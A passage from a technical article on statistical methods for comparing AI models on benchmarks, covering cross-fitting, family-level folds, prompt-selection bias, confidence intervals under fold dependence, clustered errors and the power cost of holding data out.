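The task-difficulty fit also allows for correlation between repeated runs of one task by one AI model. If runs were independent given the baseline curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. The outcome of one run is therefore very useful for predicting the next. If an evaluator put runs of the same task in different folds, the test would mostly measure whether the fit could predict another attempt at a task already in its training data. Keeping all runs of a task in the same fold makes the result apply to new tasks.

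Nguyen and Fithian assigned whole families to five folds, which also keeps the runs together, and scored each curve's out-of-fold predictions. Two of their scores, the log score and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome), evaluate the whole curve. The other two evaluate only the estimated horizons, at 50% and 80% success. At 50%, for example, the score is essentially half the weighted share of runs that failed on tasks shorter than the horizon or succeeded on longer ones.

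Each score was calculated with three sets of weights, because holding out families doesn't determine how much a large family should count. If one family has nine tasks and another has one, weighting every task equally makes the larger family count nine times as much.

| Weighting | Relative weight of the two families | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 9 to 1 | A task drawn at random from all tasks |
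| Square root of family size | 3 to 1 | A compromise, which METR uses |
| Equal families | 1 to 1 | A family drawn at random |

The spline and task-difficulty fits had better average scores than the baseline in all 12 combinations of score and weighting. The baseline beat METR's original fit in 11 of the 12. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the fits were nearly the same for the strongest AI models. For any single AI model, the difference was usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

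The new curves fit better because they are almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and steeper after that, which a straight line in $\log_2 t$ can't represent. A task that takes a human 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for these AI models than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

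Holding out whole families makes the finding more convincing. With random folds, a few large families of unusually easy 20-minute tasks could have bent the curve and also made it predict better, because other tasks from the same families would have been in the held-out data. When whole families are held out, a curve bent this way would usually have predicted the other families worse than the straight line did. METR had already tried splines without beating the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian say this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each AI model. A shared spline is fitted to the scores of all 26 AI models.

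The results apply only to these 26 AI models and to new families of the kind that METR writes, which may differ from ordinary software work. Each AI model has its own parameter $\alpha_j$, so the fits can't predict the scores of an AI model that was not included in them.

### AI models with a common base

When the reference is a panel of AI models, the models can also be related to one another. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes (versions with further training), merges or compressed copies of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication, because it makes the data look more informative than they are and biases the results toward the most popular base models.

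Suppose an evaluator ranks A's scores within a panel of 20 AI models, eight of which are fine-tunes of A's base. Those eight tend to share A's strengths and weaknesses, so A looks more typical than it is. The same happens if the evaluator estimates item difficulty from the panel's success rate. To avoid this, the evaluator can leave out every relative of A when fitting the panel and give each remaining base equal weight. The rank then compares A with AI models built on other bases. Weighting every entry equally would instead compare A with a typical upload to the leaderboard.

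Models submitted by the same contributor may need to be held out together, even if their base models differ. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture or the type of deployment and tuning did.

If the fit has to predict new AI models on new items, the evaluator should hold out both at once. The training data for each prediction then exclude all scores from the AI model's relatives and all scores on the item's family.

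### Choices made after seeing the scores

Cross-fitting prevents overfitting only in the steps that the evaluator repeats within each fold. Suppose an evaluator cross-fits a model with each of ten sets of covariates and keeps the one with the smallest residuals. Every residual is out-of-fold, but the evaluator chose that model using the held-out scores, so its residuals are probably too small.

To avoid this, the evaluator can nest the choice by setting one fold aside, comparing the ten candidates with a second round of folds within the remaining data, refitting the best one, and only then predicting the fold set aside. With five outer and five inner folds, this takes $5 \times (10 \times 5 + 1) = 255$ fits. The same method works for choosing a learner. Different outer folds may select different covariates, so the result describes the selection procedure rather than any one set of covariates.

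Choosing a subset of items can bias the comparison more. If A and R are equally good in 20 subjects and each estimated gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points, A's largest estimated lead will average about 5.6 points. An evaluator who wants to report the subject where A leads most should find it using some items and estimate the gap using others.

Developers make a similar choice when they try many prompts and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the exaggeration in that score the winner's curse. They simulated two AI models, each with several prompts, and gave every prompt the same true success rate of about 60%. On 500 items, the best of three prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, the best of ten 3.1 points, and the best of 50 4.0 points. An AI model with 50 prompts therefore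 appeared 2.5 points better than an equally good one with three, and came out ahead in 94% of 2,000 simulations. A perfect reference distribution would not correct this, because the error is in the scores of the AI model under evaluation.

The SIREN method separates choosing prompts from scoring them. It starts after the search for prompts has ended, with a fixed shortlist and a set of items that the search didn't use. The evaluator splits these items in half at random, uses one half to set a weight for each prompt, and uses the other half to measure the weighted average score. The evaluator repeats this for other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results. In the simulation with identical prompts, SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

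The weights are proportional to $e^{s_k/T}$, where $s_k$ is prompt $k$'s score on the first half and the constant $T$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest-scoring prompt. Gradual weights make the error easier to estimate. In a simulation with two prompts of slightly different quality, 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method always picked the better-scoring prompt, and at least 93.7% of the time with gradual weights.

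But the choice of $T$ also changes what SIREN measures. The simulations used $T = 0.1$, while the main experiments on real AI models used $T = 1$. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at $T = 1$ a prompt that scores 40% gets only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$ times the weight of one that scores 30%. The result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, but a developer who deploys the best prompt wants to know how well that prompt performs.

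This makes the results on real benchmarks hard to interpret. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 11 AI models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with two search methods and four search budgets, for 176 combinations. The best prompt's score averaged 1.85 points above the reference value for SIREN's weighted average, but much of that could be a real difference between the best prompt and the average one. When they compared each method with its own target, the best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high. That figure probably understates the winner's curse, because the comparison treats each prompt's average on the observed items as its true success rate and so ignores any luck the winner had on those items. The simulation is better evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how large the problem usually is, because real prompts are rarely identical.

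Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, which reruns the whole search in each outer fold. They ran 20 complete searches for one AI model on the law questions, and the chosen prompts solved 32.4% of the outer test items. SIREN's estimate was 32.7%, while its weighted rule scored 32.0% on those items. Although the results are close, the two methods estimate different quantities. Nested cross-validation estimates how well a developer would do by searching again and deploying the winner, so it includes chance variation between searches. SIREN takes one finished search as given, which requires much less computation and is enough if the developer doesn't plan to repeat the search.

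## Confidence intervals and tests after cross-fitting

Cross-fitting compares each score with a reference fitted without that score, which removes the bias from overfitting. The width of the confidence interval still has to account for sampling error in the reference and dependence between the folds.

### Treating the reference as known

In the first example, AI models A and B were equally good but answered different mixes of easy and hard items. An evaluator who uses B as the reference and treats its success rates as exact would compute a standard error of 2.3 points from A's residuals alone. But B's success rate on hard items comes from only 100 scores, and most of the comparison depends on it. Including B's sampling error raises the standard error to 4.4 points, so the narrower interval would have about 70% coverage. Running A on more items would not fix this, because B's part of the standard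 error stays at 3.7 points.

The standard error for the cross-fitted gap already includes this part of the uncertainty, through the spread of the reference's weighted residuals. It no longer does if the evaluator drops the correction term, or uses a published reference curve without the scores it was estimated from.

The omission is easier to miss with ranks. Suppose 50 people each attempted one task of a certain kind, and the evaluator ranks 1,000 of A's scores among theirs. If those 50 people happened to do badly, all 1,000 ranks are too high together. When A and the people have the same continuous score distribution, any two of A's ranks have a correlation of only 1/52, or about 0.02. That is enough to give the average rank a standard error of 0.042, while the formula for independent values gives 0.009. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller figure would cover the truth about a third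 of the time. A better variance for the average rank is

$$\frac{s_U^2}{m} + \frac{s_V^2}{n},$$

where $m$ is the number of A's scores, $n$ is the number of reference scores, and $s_U^2$ is the variance of A's ranks. To get $s_V^2$, the evaluator finds the share of A's scores that beat each reference score and takes the variance of those shares.

A shared reference also makes the results of different AI models correlated. If the evaluator ranks 1,000 scores from a third AI model, C, among the same 50 people, and C has the same score distribution too, the average ranks of A and C correlate at about 0.95. Five AI models that all rank above the human baseline are therefore much weaker evidence than five comparisons with separate human samples. The difference between A's average rank and C's has a standard error of only 0.013, because most of the error from the human sample cancels.

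### Which fit the interval describes

The adjusted mean gap is a property of the two AI models, so its definition doesn't depend on how well the evaluator fits the reference. Some other quantities do depend on the fit, such as a classifier's accuracy at telling A's scores from R's. With $K$ folds there are $K$ fits, and Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, build an interval for their average error on new data:

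$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K E\left[h(Z, \hat f_k)\mid \hat f_k\right].$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the fit computed without fold $k$, and $h(Z, \hat f_k)$ is its loss on a new observation $Z$. This is the error someone would get by picking one of the $K$ fits at random for each new item.

An evaluator who plans to refit on all the data and publish the result needs the error of that final fit instead. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) design intervals for this error in *Cross-validation*. They estimate the mean squared difference between the cross-validation estimate and the final fit's error. This mean squared difference includes both bias and variance.

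The two errors can differ noticeably. In the example with 500 items and 100 coefficients, the five fits have an expected squared error of about $1.33\,\sigma^2$ on new items, while a fit to all 500 scores has about $1.25\,\sigma^2$. The difference is roughly one standard error of the estimate. An interval that covers the error of the five fits 95% of the time would cover the error of the full fit only about 83% of the time.

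### When the usual interval works

With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their items, and each test item also helps train the other four fits. The usual interval does not account for this overlap. It is the average out-of-fold loss plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt n$.

Bayle and colleagues prove that this interval is nevertheless correct in large samples if the learner is stable enough. Let $\gamma$ be the average squared change in the loss on a new item when the evaluator replaces one training item, after subtracting the part of the change that is common to all new items. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between items of the loss, averaged over possible training sets. For independent items, and apart from a technical condition on extreme losses, the interval is valid if

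$$\frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2} \to 0.$$

The common part doesn't count because it changes the true error of the fits along with the estimate. A fit can also be stable enough even if it overfits. For example, a nearest-neighbor fit reproduces every training score exactly, but replacing one item changes few of its predictions.

They tested the interval with ten folds on data about particle collisions and flight delays, using samples of 700 to 11,000 observations. For stable versions of random forests, neural networks and regularized regressions, coverage was near 95% even with 700 observations. A popular alternative that repeatedly draws new training and test sets had coverage well below 95% in every case.

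### Two fits that are almost equally good

Statisticians often compare how well two learners predict, using the difference between the two fits' losses as the loss for each item. If both fits approach the same curve as the data grow, this difference shrinks toward zero, and so does $\sigma^2$. Instability that was negligible for each fit alone can then be large compared with $\sigma^2$.

Bayle and colleagues saw this when they weakened the regularization of a neural network and let a forest's trees grow deeper. Tests comparing the two gave too many false positives, except the one based on a single split. The intervals for each learner's error remained good.

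Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that this can happen even in very favorable conditions. They fit the lasso twice to the same linear data, with slightly different penalties, and compare the two fits. Each fit is stable on its own, but for their difference $n\gamma/\sigma^2$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$ if at least one covariate has no effect and the penalty grows at a usual rate. Collecting more data therefore doesn't make the interval valid. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, didn't have this problem in their simulations.

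Their alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each fit's error and subtract opposite ends. If the intervals are 9 to 11 and 8 to 10, the difference lies between −1 and 3 with at least 95% confidence in large samples. This method requires only that each interval be valid, but the resulting interval can be much too wide because the method ignores that both fits usually do badly on the same items.

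Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, attributes the undercoverage to terms that cancel when two fits are compared. In large samples, the error in each fit's estimated performance is mostly an average of one contribution per item. When two fits have the same limit, those contributions are the same and cancel in the difference. The normal approximation describes only those contributions and omits the smaller remaining noise, which depends on how the fits were trained.

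To compare a flexible fit with a simple baseline, such as the overall average, Fava first tests whether any of the out-of-fold fits beats the baseline. The terms don't cancel for a single fold, because the flexible fit's error is averaged over that fold and the baseline's over all the data. The test combines the folds and allows for their overlap. If the test shows an improvement, the evaluator reports the usual interval. Otherwise the evaluator stretches the interval to include zero, so −5 to −1 becomes −5 to 0. This procedure can still undercover when the flexible fit is only slightly better. A more cautious version requires the improvement to exceed a margin chosen in advance.

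### Estimating the correlation between folds

Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, instead measures the dependence and includes it in the standard error. "Nonregularity" here means that the items' contributions, even after rescaling, need not converge to a fixed function as the data grow.

The dependence can be very strong. Suppose A and R are identical, and the evaluator has 400 scores on 200 pairs of similar items, with one member of each pair in each of two folds. Each score is equally likely to have come from A or from R. A nearest-neighbor classifier guesses that a score came from the same AI model as its partner in the other fold. If 54% of the pairs match, the classifier is right 54% of the time in both folds. Its expected accuracy is 50%, so there is no overfitting, but the second fold only repeats the result of the first. The usual standard error for 400 guesses is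 2.5 percentage points, while the true one is 3.5, which reduces the coverage of a 95% confidence interval to about 83%.

With two folds and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the standard error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual results. In the example $\rho$ is 1. To estimate it in general, the evaluator can:

1. Draw a random half of each fold and train a fit on each half.
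2. Test each fit on the other fold, and subtract its average result on the half that wasn't drawn from its average on the half that was.
3. Divide both differences by their estimated standard deviations and multiply them together.
4. Repeat this many times and average the products.

Each difference is zero on average, because it comes from applying one fit to two random samples. The products are positive on average only if training one fit and testing the other on the same items makes the two results correlated.

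Fava simulated outcomes that the covariates could not predict and compared two learners with the simple average of the training fold. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the difference in squared error across 2,400 simulations per setting.

| Learner and type of noise | 1,000 observations, correlation ignored | 1,000, correlation estimated | 2,000, correlation ignored | 2,000, correlation estimated |
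|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, normal | 91.7% | 94.2% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| Neural network, skewed | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 94.4% |
| Random forest, normal | 85.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Random forest, skewed | 89.0% | 95.3% | 90.4% | 95.8% |

The correlation must have been about 0.8 if it alone explains the 85.5%. In a related test of whether a fit has any predictive power, coverage ranged from 84.5% to 92.4% without the adjustment and from 94.1% to 95.7% with it.

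The method requires local dependence, meaning that a training item mainly affects predictions for similar items. This is plausible for forests and other flexible learners. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so one training item can change every prediction. The normal approximation may then fail unless the fit is stable enough to meet the older condition.

### Two AI models are not two fits

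All of these failures concern statistical fits that learn from the evaluator's data. AI models A and R don't change when the evaluator moves an item from one fold to another. Even if they are equally good overall, they usually don't solve exactly the same items. Suppose both solve 70% of items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between their scores on an item then has a variance of 0.21, however many items there are, and the average difference over 400 items has a standard error of 2.3 points. The usual paired interval works here, and so does the interval for the cross-fitted gap if errors in the weights and the reference fit leave little bias. The exception is when the two models give the same score on almost every item.

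But an evaluator can end up comparing fits instead of AI models without noticing. To test whether A and R differ at all, the evaluator might fit one score distribution that uses the AI model's name as a covariate and another that doesn't, then compare their out-of-fold log scores. If A and R are equal, both fits approach the same distribution, and the usual interval can fail in exactly the case the test is meant to identify. Choosing between two shapes of reference curve, as Nguyen and Fithian did, carries the same risk.

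### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Lee, Cha and Kim describe two ways to test whether A and R have the same score distribution at every value of the covariates. The first is to test whether the score is independent of the AI model's name given the covariates. The evaluator can use any existing test of conditional independence but must accept its assumptions. The second is to weight R's items so that their covariates have the same distribution as A's. If the conditional score distributions are equal, the weighted sample has the same joint distribution of covariates and scores as A's sample. The evaluator can test this with a standard two-sample test that allows for weights.

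Weighting requires accurate weights and an R that has answered every kind of item that A answered. In the first example, the AI models are equal at each difficulty, but A's average rank among B's scores is 0.40 without weights. The correct weights bring it to 0.50. If the evaluator estimates the weight of a hard item as 2.7 instead of 3, and adjusts the weight of easy items to compensate, the average rank is 0.485. The difference of 0.015 from 0.5 is well within the sampling error with 400 items per AI model, but with 40,000 it would be more than six standard errors, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the AI models differ.

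Ranking the raw scores can miss a real difference, as it did for the steady AI model and the all-or-nothing one. A classifier like Chen and Lei's distinguisher can learn a better ordering. Let $h_j$ be the share of A's observations that the classifier rates as more typical of A than R's observation $j$, counting ties as half. The test statistic is the weighted average of the $h_j$. Errors in the weights cause false positives. A poor classifier makes the test less likely to detect a difference but doesn't by itself cause false positives, because any fixed rating gives one half on average when there is no difference.

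Chen and Lei's debiased test reduces the effect of those errors. A U-statistic is an average over groups of observations, here over pairs with one from each AI model. The debiased version also learns $m(x)$, the expected value of $h_j$ when R's item has covariates $x$, and uses

$$\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{j\in R}\hat w(X_j)\left(h_j-\hat m(X_j)\right)+\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\hat m(X_i),$$

with out-of-fold estimates throughout. As with the adjusted mean gap, the remaining bias is a product of two errors, one in $\hat w$ and one in $\hat m$. The product can still be too large when there are many covariates, which may be why the corrected test still gave too many false positives in their simulation with 500 covariates.

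With 400 scores from each AI model there are 160,000 pairs, but each score appears in 400 of them, so the evaluator has to calculate the standard error from the 800 scores instead of treating the pairs as independent. Cross-fitting the classifier also makes the folds dependent, as in the example with matched pairs, and Chen and Lei's proof for their cross-fitted test assumes a stable classifier. If the evaluator assigned items to the AI models at random, a permutation test avoids that assumption. The evaluator shuffles the labels A and R many times and repeats the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the fitting, so the shuffled results have the same dependence between folds as the original result.

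### Families of related items

Keeping a family of items in one fold prevents the fit from using that family's scores to predict them, but the scores are still correlated. If the whole family is unusually hard for R, every out-of-fold residual in it tends to be too low.

Suppose 400 items form 40 families of ten, and half of the residual variance is common to the family. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times that for independent items, so the 400 items give about as much precision as 73 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval calculated as if the items were independent would have about 60% coverage. When both AI models answered the same items, part of the family effect usually cancels in the difference.

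A clustered standard error allows for these relationships by adding up the contributions within each family before measuring their spread:

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_f\Big(\sum_{i\in f}(\hat\varphi_i-\bar\varphi)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\hat\varphi_i$ is item $i$'s estimated contribution to the gap, $\bar\varphi$ is the average contribution, and $f$ runs over the families. If A and R answered different items from the same family, both sets of contributions belong in the same inner sum.

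The formula needs a reasonable number of families. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories, and a common adjustment for so few is to multiply the standard error by 2.20 instead of 1.96. This is still approximate when a few repositories supply most of the items.

### Different folds, different answers

Two evaluators with the same scores can get different results because they divided the items differently. Averaging over several random divisions reduces this variation. If the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between divisions, the average over 20 independent divisions has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. Each division requires refitting the reference and keeping families together.

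Repetition reduces only the variation caused by the folds. The benchmark still has the same items, so the evaluator should not divide the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{20}$. Chernozhukov and his coauthors also suggest taking the median estimate, which limits the influence of an unusual split. For each repetition, the evaluator squares the standard error and adds the squared difference between that repetition's estimate and the median estimate. The standard error of the median estimate is the square root of the median of these sums.

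Fava's 2025 paper provides a way to check whether the evaluator has run enough repetitions. From one analysis with p-value $p_1$, the evaluator computes a margin $\hat\delta$ such that a second analysis of the same data, with new folds, has at most about a 5% chance of a p-value above $p_1 + \hat\delta$. If $p_1$ is 0.03 and the margin is 0.04, new folds could plausibly make the result nonsignificant, so the evaluator needs more repetitions. Fava suggests that the number of repetitions be at least a small fraction of the sample size, such as 50 repetitions for 500 items.

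In the same paper, Fava tried this on 319 households in Ghana, 22 of which were below the poverty line 13 years after a first survey. He used a random forest to predict later poverty from the first survey, with three folds and 200 repetitions. Fava then reran the whole analysis thousands of times with new folds and consistently found that the forest predicted better than the overall average.

The evaluator should fix the number of repetitions before looking at the results. Trying 20 divisions and reporting the most favorable one would be another choice made after seeing the scores.

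## What cross-fitting costs in statistical power

A valid test can still miss a real gap. Holding scores out of the fit can reduce power because it may leave fewer items for the comparison and because each fit uses fewer scores. Cross-fitting avoids the first loss, and the size of the second depends mostly on how complicated the fit is.

### Fewer items in the comparison

Suppose each item's contribution to the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. Paired differences between two AI models have about this standard deviation if the models disagree on a quarter of right-or-wrong items. The smallest gap that a two-sided 5% test detects with 80% power is then

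$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n},$$

which is about 6.3 points with 500 items and 8.9 points with 250. An evaluator who sets aside half of 500 items for fitting therefore needs a gap 41% larger. If the true gap is 6.3 points, power falls from 80% to 51%, and restoring it takes another 500 items. With cross-fitting, all 500 items enter the comparison.

An evaluator faces this choice when the AI models answered different items, or when the measure itself has to be learned, like a classifier's accuracy. The choice doesn't arise for the mean gap on shared items, because the predictions cancel.

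Cai, Guo and Hu (2026), in *MATCH*, prove that cross-fitting has more power than a single split for a family of tests of whether a flexible fit predicts better than a restricted one. The tests apply when the outcome is a whole distribution, a matrix or a point on a sphere, and can be used, for example, to check whether an extra covariate helps. If there is nothing extra to find, the two fits are almost equally good, and ordinary intervals can fail. The tests therefore multiply each loss by an independent random number with mean 1, which adds noise but keeps the test statistic approximately normal.

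The theorem concerns differences small enough that detection is uncertain. Let the flexible fit's true advantage in loss be $\kappa/\sqrt n$, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one observation's contribution to the statistic, and let $\rho$ be the share of the data that the single split uses for fitting. In large samples both statistics are normal with variance 1, and their means are

$$\text{cross-fitted: } -\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{single split: } -\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}.$$

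The test rejects when the statistic is far enough below zero, so the cross-fitted version always has more power than the single split. With an even split and a 5% test, the single split has about 55% power when cross-fitting has 80%. The number of folds doesn't appear in the result because the theorem assumes that errors in the fits become negligible. The result therefore includes only the loss from using fewer observations in the comparison.

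Cai and colleagues also compared a single even split with five-fold cross-fitting in simulated samples of 200 and 400 observations. The cross-fitted test generally detected more of the real effects. Across 18 settings with 500 simulations each, its false positive rate ranged from 2.0% to 7.4%, and the single split's ranged from 2.4% to 5.8%. Both rates were usually close to the intended 5%, so a looser test doesn't explain the extra detections. Cross-fitting had a much larger advantage in Fava's *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2026), but partly because the single-split method used conservative cutoffs.

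### A noisier reference

Even with every item in the comparison, each fit sees only a fraction $(K-1)/K$ of the data. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the exact cost for least squares with normally distributed covariates. A fit with $p$ coefficients, learned from $n_{\text{train}}$ scores with noise variance $\sigma^2$, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 p/(n_{\text{train}}-p-1)$ on a new item. The out-of-fold residuals then have variance

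$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n_{\text{train}} - p - 1}\right).$$

The table applies this to 500 items and gives each variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$. Dividing the number of items compared by that multiple gives the number of items that would be equally informative if the evaluator knew the reference perfectly.

| Scheme | Items per fit | Items compared | Variance, 100 coefficients | Equivalent items | Variance, 10 coefficients | Equivalent items |
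|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single even split | 250 | 250 | 1.67 | 150 | 1.04 | 240 |
| 2 folds | 250 | 500 | 1.67 | 299 | 1.04 | 480 |
| 5 folds | 400 | 500 | 1.33 | 375 | 1.03 | 487 |
| 10 folds | 450 | 500 | 1.29 | 389 | 1.02 | 489 |
| 500 folds | 499 | 500 | 1.25 | 400 | 1.02 | 490 |

If the smallest detectable gap is 6.3 points with a perfect reference, it rises to about 7.2 points with five folds and 100 coefficients, and to about 11.5 with a single even split. With five folds and ten coefficients, it stays at 6.3. Cutting the coefficients from 100 to 10 therefore lowers the gap far more than any increase in the number of folds.

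Benchmark covariates are mostly categories, so the exact figures don't apply. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves more generally that the expected error of least squares is at least as large on new draws as on new responses at the old covariate values. For a table of group averages, the added error is largest in the groups with the fewest items. With 100 groups of five items each, splitting every group evenly leaves two or three scores to estimate its average, and random splits leave some groups with none.

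Having fewer training scores hurts more when a classifier measures the gap, because a worse classifier also detects a smaller difference. In Chen and Lei's test, the share of pairs that the classifier orders correctly can fall short of the best possible share by up to twice the average error in its estimated likelihood ratio. They simulated data with 200 covariates and 1,000 to 3,000 observations. With five folds, each classifier trained on 80% of the data, compared with 50% in their single split, and the cross-fitted test had more power at every sample size. False positive rates were 3.6% to 5.2% with cross-fitting and 4.4% to 5.4% with the single split. When only five of the 200 covariates mattered, a lasso classifier gave clearly more power than ordinary logistic regression or boosted trees using the same five folds.

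### Detections that were false positives

Same-sample fitting can look more powerful than cross-fitting because it produces more significant results. The deep decision tree in the simulation by Ji and colleagues, where the true mean was zero, shows how much of this advantage can come from false positives. Suppose the true mean were 0.1 and nothing else changed. The first column below follows from their coverage results or from the cutoff itself, and the second was calculated with a normal approximation.

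| Fit | Significant results, true mean 0 | Significant results, true mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep tree, same-sample | 55.5% | 90% |
| Deep tree, same-sample, corrected cutoff | 5% | 45% |
| Deep tree, cross-fitted | 6% | 36% |
| Polynomial, cross-fitted | 4.5% | 53% |
| No fit, expert grades only | 5% | 44% |

Cross-fitting the tree reduces power by nine percentage points compared with a same-sample test whose cutoff allows only 5% false positives. The loss appears to be 54 points when the same-sample test uses its uncorrected cutoff, which allows more false positives. An evaluator couldn't use the corrected cutoff in practice, because it depends on the true standard deviation, which the same-sample residuals understate.

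The polynomial does better than the tree under either scheme. An evaluator who loses a significant result after cross-fitting should therefore try a simpler fit on the next benchmark before attributing the loss to the data splitting. Trying several fits on the same scores until one gives a significant result would also raise the false positive rate.

### How many folds

Theoretical results mostly favor using many folds. *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds* (2024) studies estimators like the cross-fitted gap, for learners such as local polynomial regression. It finds that leave-one-out, with one observation per fold, is the best choice in large samples and recommends as many folds as computation allows. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for estimates of a fit's error. The number of folds, $K$, doesn't affect the largest part of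 the variance, and leave-one-out generally minimizes the rest. Under one further condition, an evaluator who can run 20 fits gets a lower variance from a single division into 20 folds than from four divisions into five folds each.

The gains in practice are usually small after the first few folds:

- Cai and colleagues found slightly less power with two folds than with five, and almost the same power with ten. They recommend five.
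- In the simulations of *Causal machine learning methods and use of cross-fitting* (2024), estimates varied slightly less with five or more folds than with two in small samples. With 2,000 observations the spread was similar, and in one scenario two folds gave less bias.
- An early version of the double machine learning paper, *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), reports smaller standard errors with five folds than with two for every method in one application, but warns that this isn't a general rule.

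More folds can reduce power if the evaluator tests each fold separately. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, test whether a covariate matters to a fitted model by replacing it with a neutral value, such as its average, and counting the held-out observations on which the prediction gets worse. A count well above half is evidence that the covariate matters. With $K$ folds, they either pool all the observations into one test or test each fold separately with a Bonferroni correction, which finds the covariate significant only if at least one fold's p-value is below $5\%/K$.

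Suppose masking a covariate worsens 55% of predictions. A one-sided sign test then needs about 616 observations for 80% power. If fit quality stays the same and the folds are independent, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Use of the 616 observations | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| One pooled test | 80% |
| Single even split, one test on 308 | 54% |
| Five folds, separate tests with Bonferroni | 44% |
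| Ten folds, separate tests with Bonferroni | 31% |

Separate tests in five folds have less power here than a single split, even though they use every observation. Pooling the folds preserves power, but Giesecke and colleagues point out that its validity is unclear because the folds share training data. An evaluator who pools should use a standard error that allows for dependence between folds, or a learner stable enough that the dependence is negligible.

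Their own cross-fitting experiment provides little evidence about power. It used five folds on 1.5 million simulated observations, and both methods detected all 12 relevant covariates in all ten trials. With that much data, the single split had already done so in the regression task, leaving no power to gain. They base the claim that five folds are enough on *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018), which predicts that leave-one-out has the most power but reports much higher power with as few as five folds.

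### When an adjustment adds more noise than it removes

A reference fit can also reduce noise when the comparison is already fair, for instance when each AI model answered a random subset of the items. In that case, the fit helps only if it removes more variance than its estimation error adds.

Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, measured both sides of this trade-off with training runs in place of items. Training the same AI model twice gives slightly different accuracy, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Huang trained three image-recognition networks (ResNet-18, ViT-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny) on three datasets, 50 times each, for a total of nine settings and 450 runs. The adjustment uses a statistic logged early in training to explain part of the variation in final accuracy:

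$$\tilde Y_s = Y_s - \hat\theta\,(X_s - \hat\mu_X).$$

$Y_s$ is the final accuracy of run $s$, and $X_s$ is the logged statistic, which in the main analysis is the validation loss (the error on held-out images) a third of the way through training. The coefficient $\hat\theta$ and the average $\hat\mu_X$ come from the four of five folds that don't contain run $s$. Huang fitted a separate regression for each network, since a shared one could remove part of the real difference between two networks along with the noise.

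There are nine pairs of networks to compare, three on each dataset. With 10 runs per network, the adjustment widened the confidence interval for all nine, by 0.1% to 12.4%. With 50 runs, it narrowed the interval for eight pairs, by 1.9% to 8.8%, and widened it for the other by 1.4%.

A short calculation explains why the number of runs matters. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the statistic and final accuracy. With the right coefficient, the adjustment would remove a share $\rho^2$ of the variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The estimated coefficient, however, has an error variance of about

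$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2}{n_{\text{train}}\,\sigma_X^2},$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the statistic. On a new run this error is multiplied by the statistic's deviation from its mean, so it adds about $(1-\rho^2)\sigma_Y^2/n_{\text{train}}$ to the variance. For a weak correlation that is close to $\sigma_Y^2/n_{\text{train}}$, and the net share removed is

$$\rho^2 - \frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

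The adjustment therefore helps only if $\rho^2 > 1/n_{\text{train}}$, which is Huang's rule. With five folds, the squared correlation must exceed 2.5% for 50 runs and 12.5% for 10 runs.

The rule overstates the variance reduction for very small samples. For ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the adjustment removed 14.1% of the variance with 50 runs. That implies a squared correlation of about 17%, so the rule predicts a reduction of about 8% with 15 runs, but the actual reduction was 2.8%. With eight training runs and normally distributed data, the variance added by estimating the coefficient is closer to 20% than to 12.5%.

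### Searching for a better covariate

Validation loss was one of hundreds of logged statistics, and others often had a stronger relationship with final accuracy. Within each training fold, Huang tried picking the most correlated statistic from among 672 to 1,719 candidates, depending on the setting. The choice never used the held-out runs, so overfitting couldn't make the result look good, but it did make the adjustment poor.

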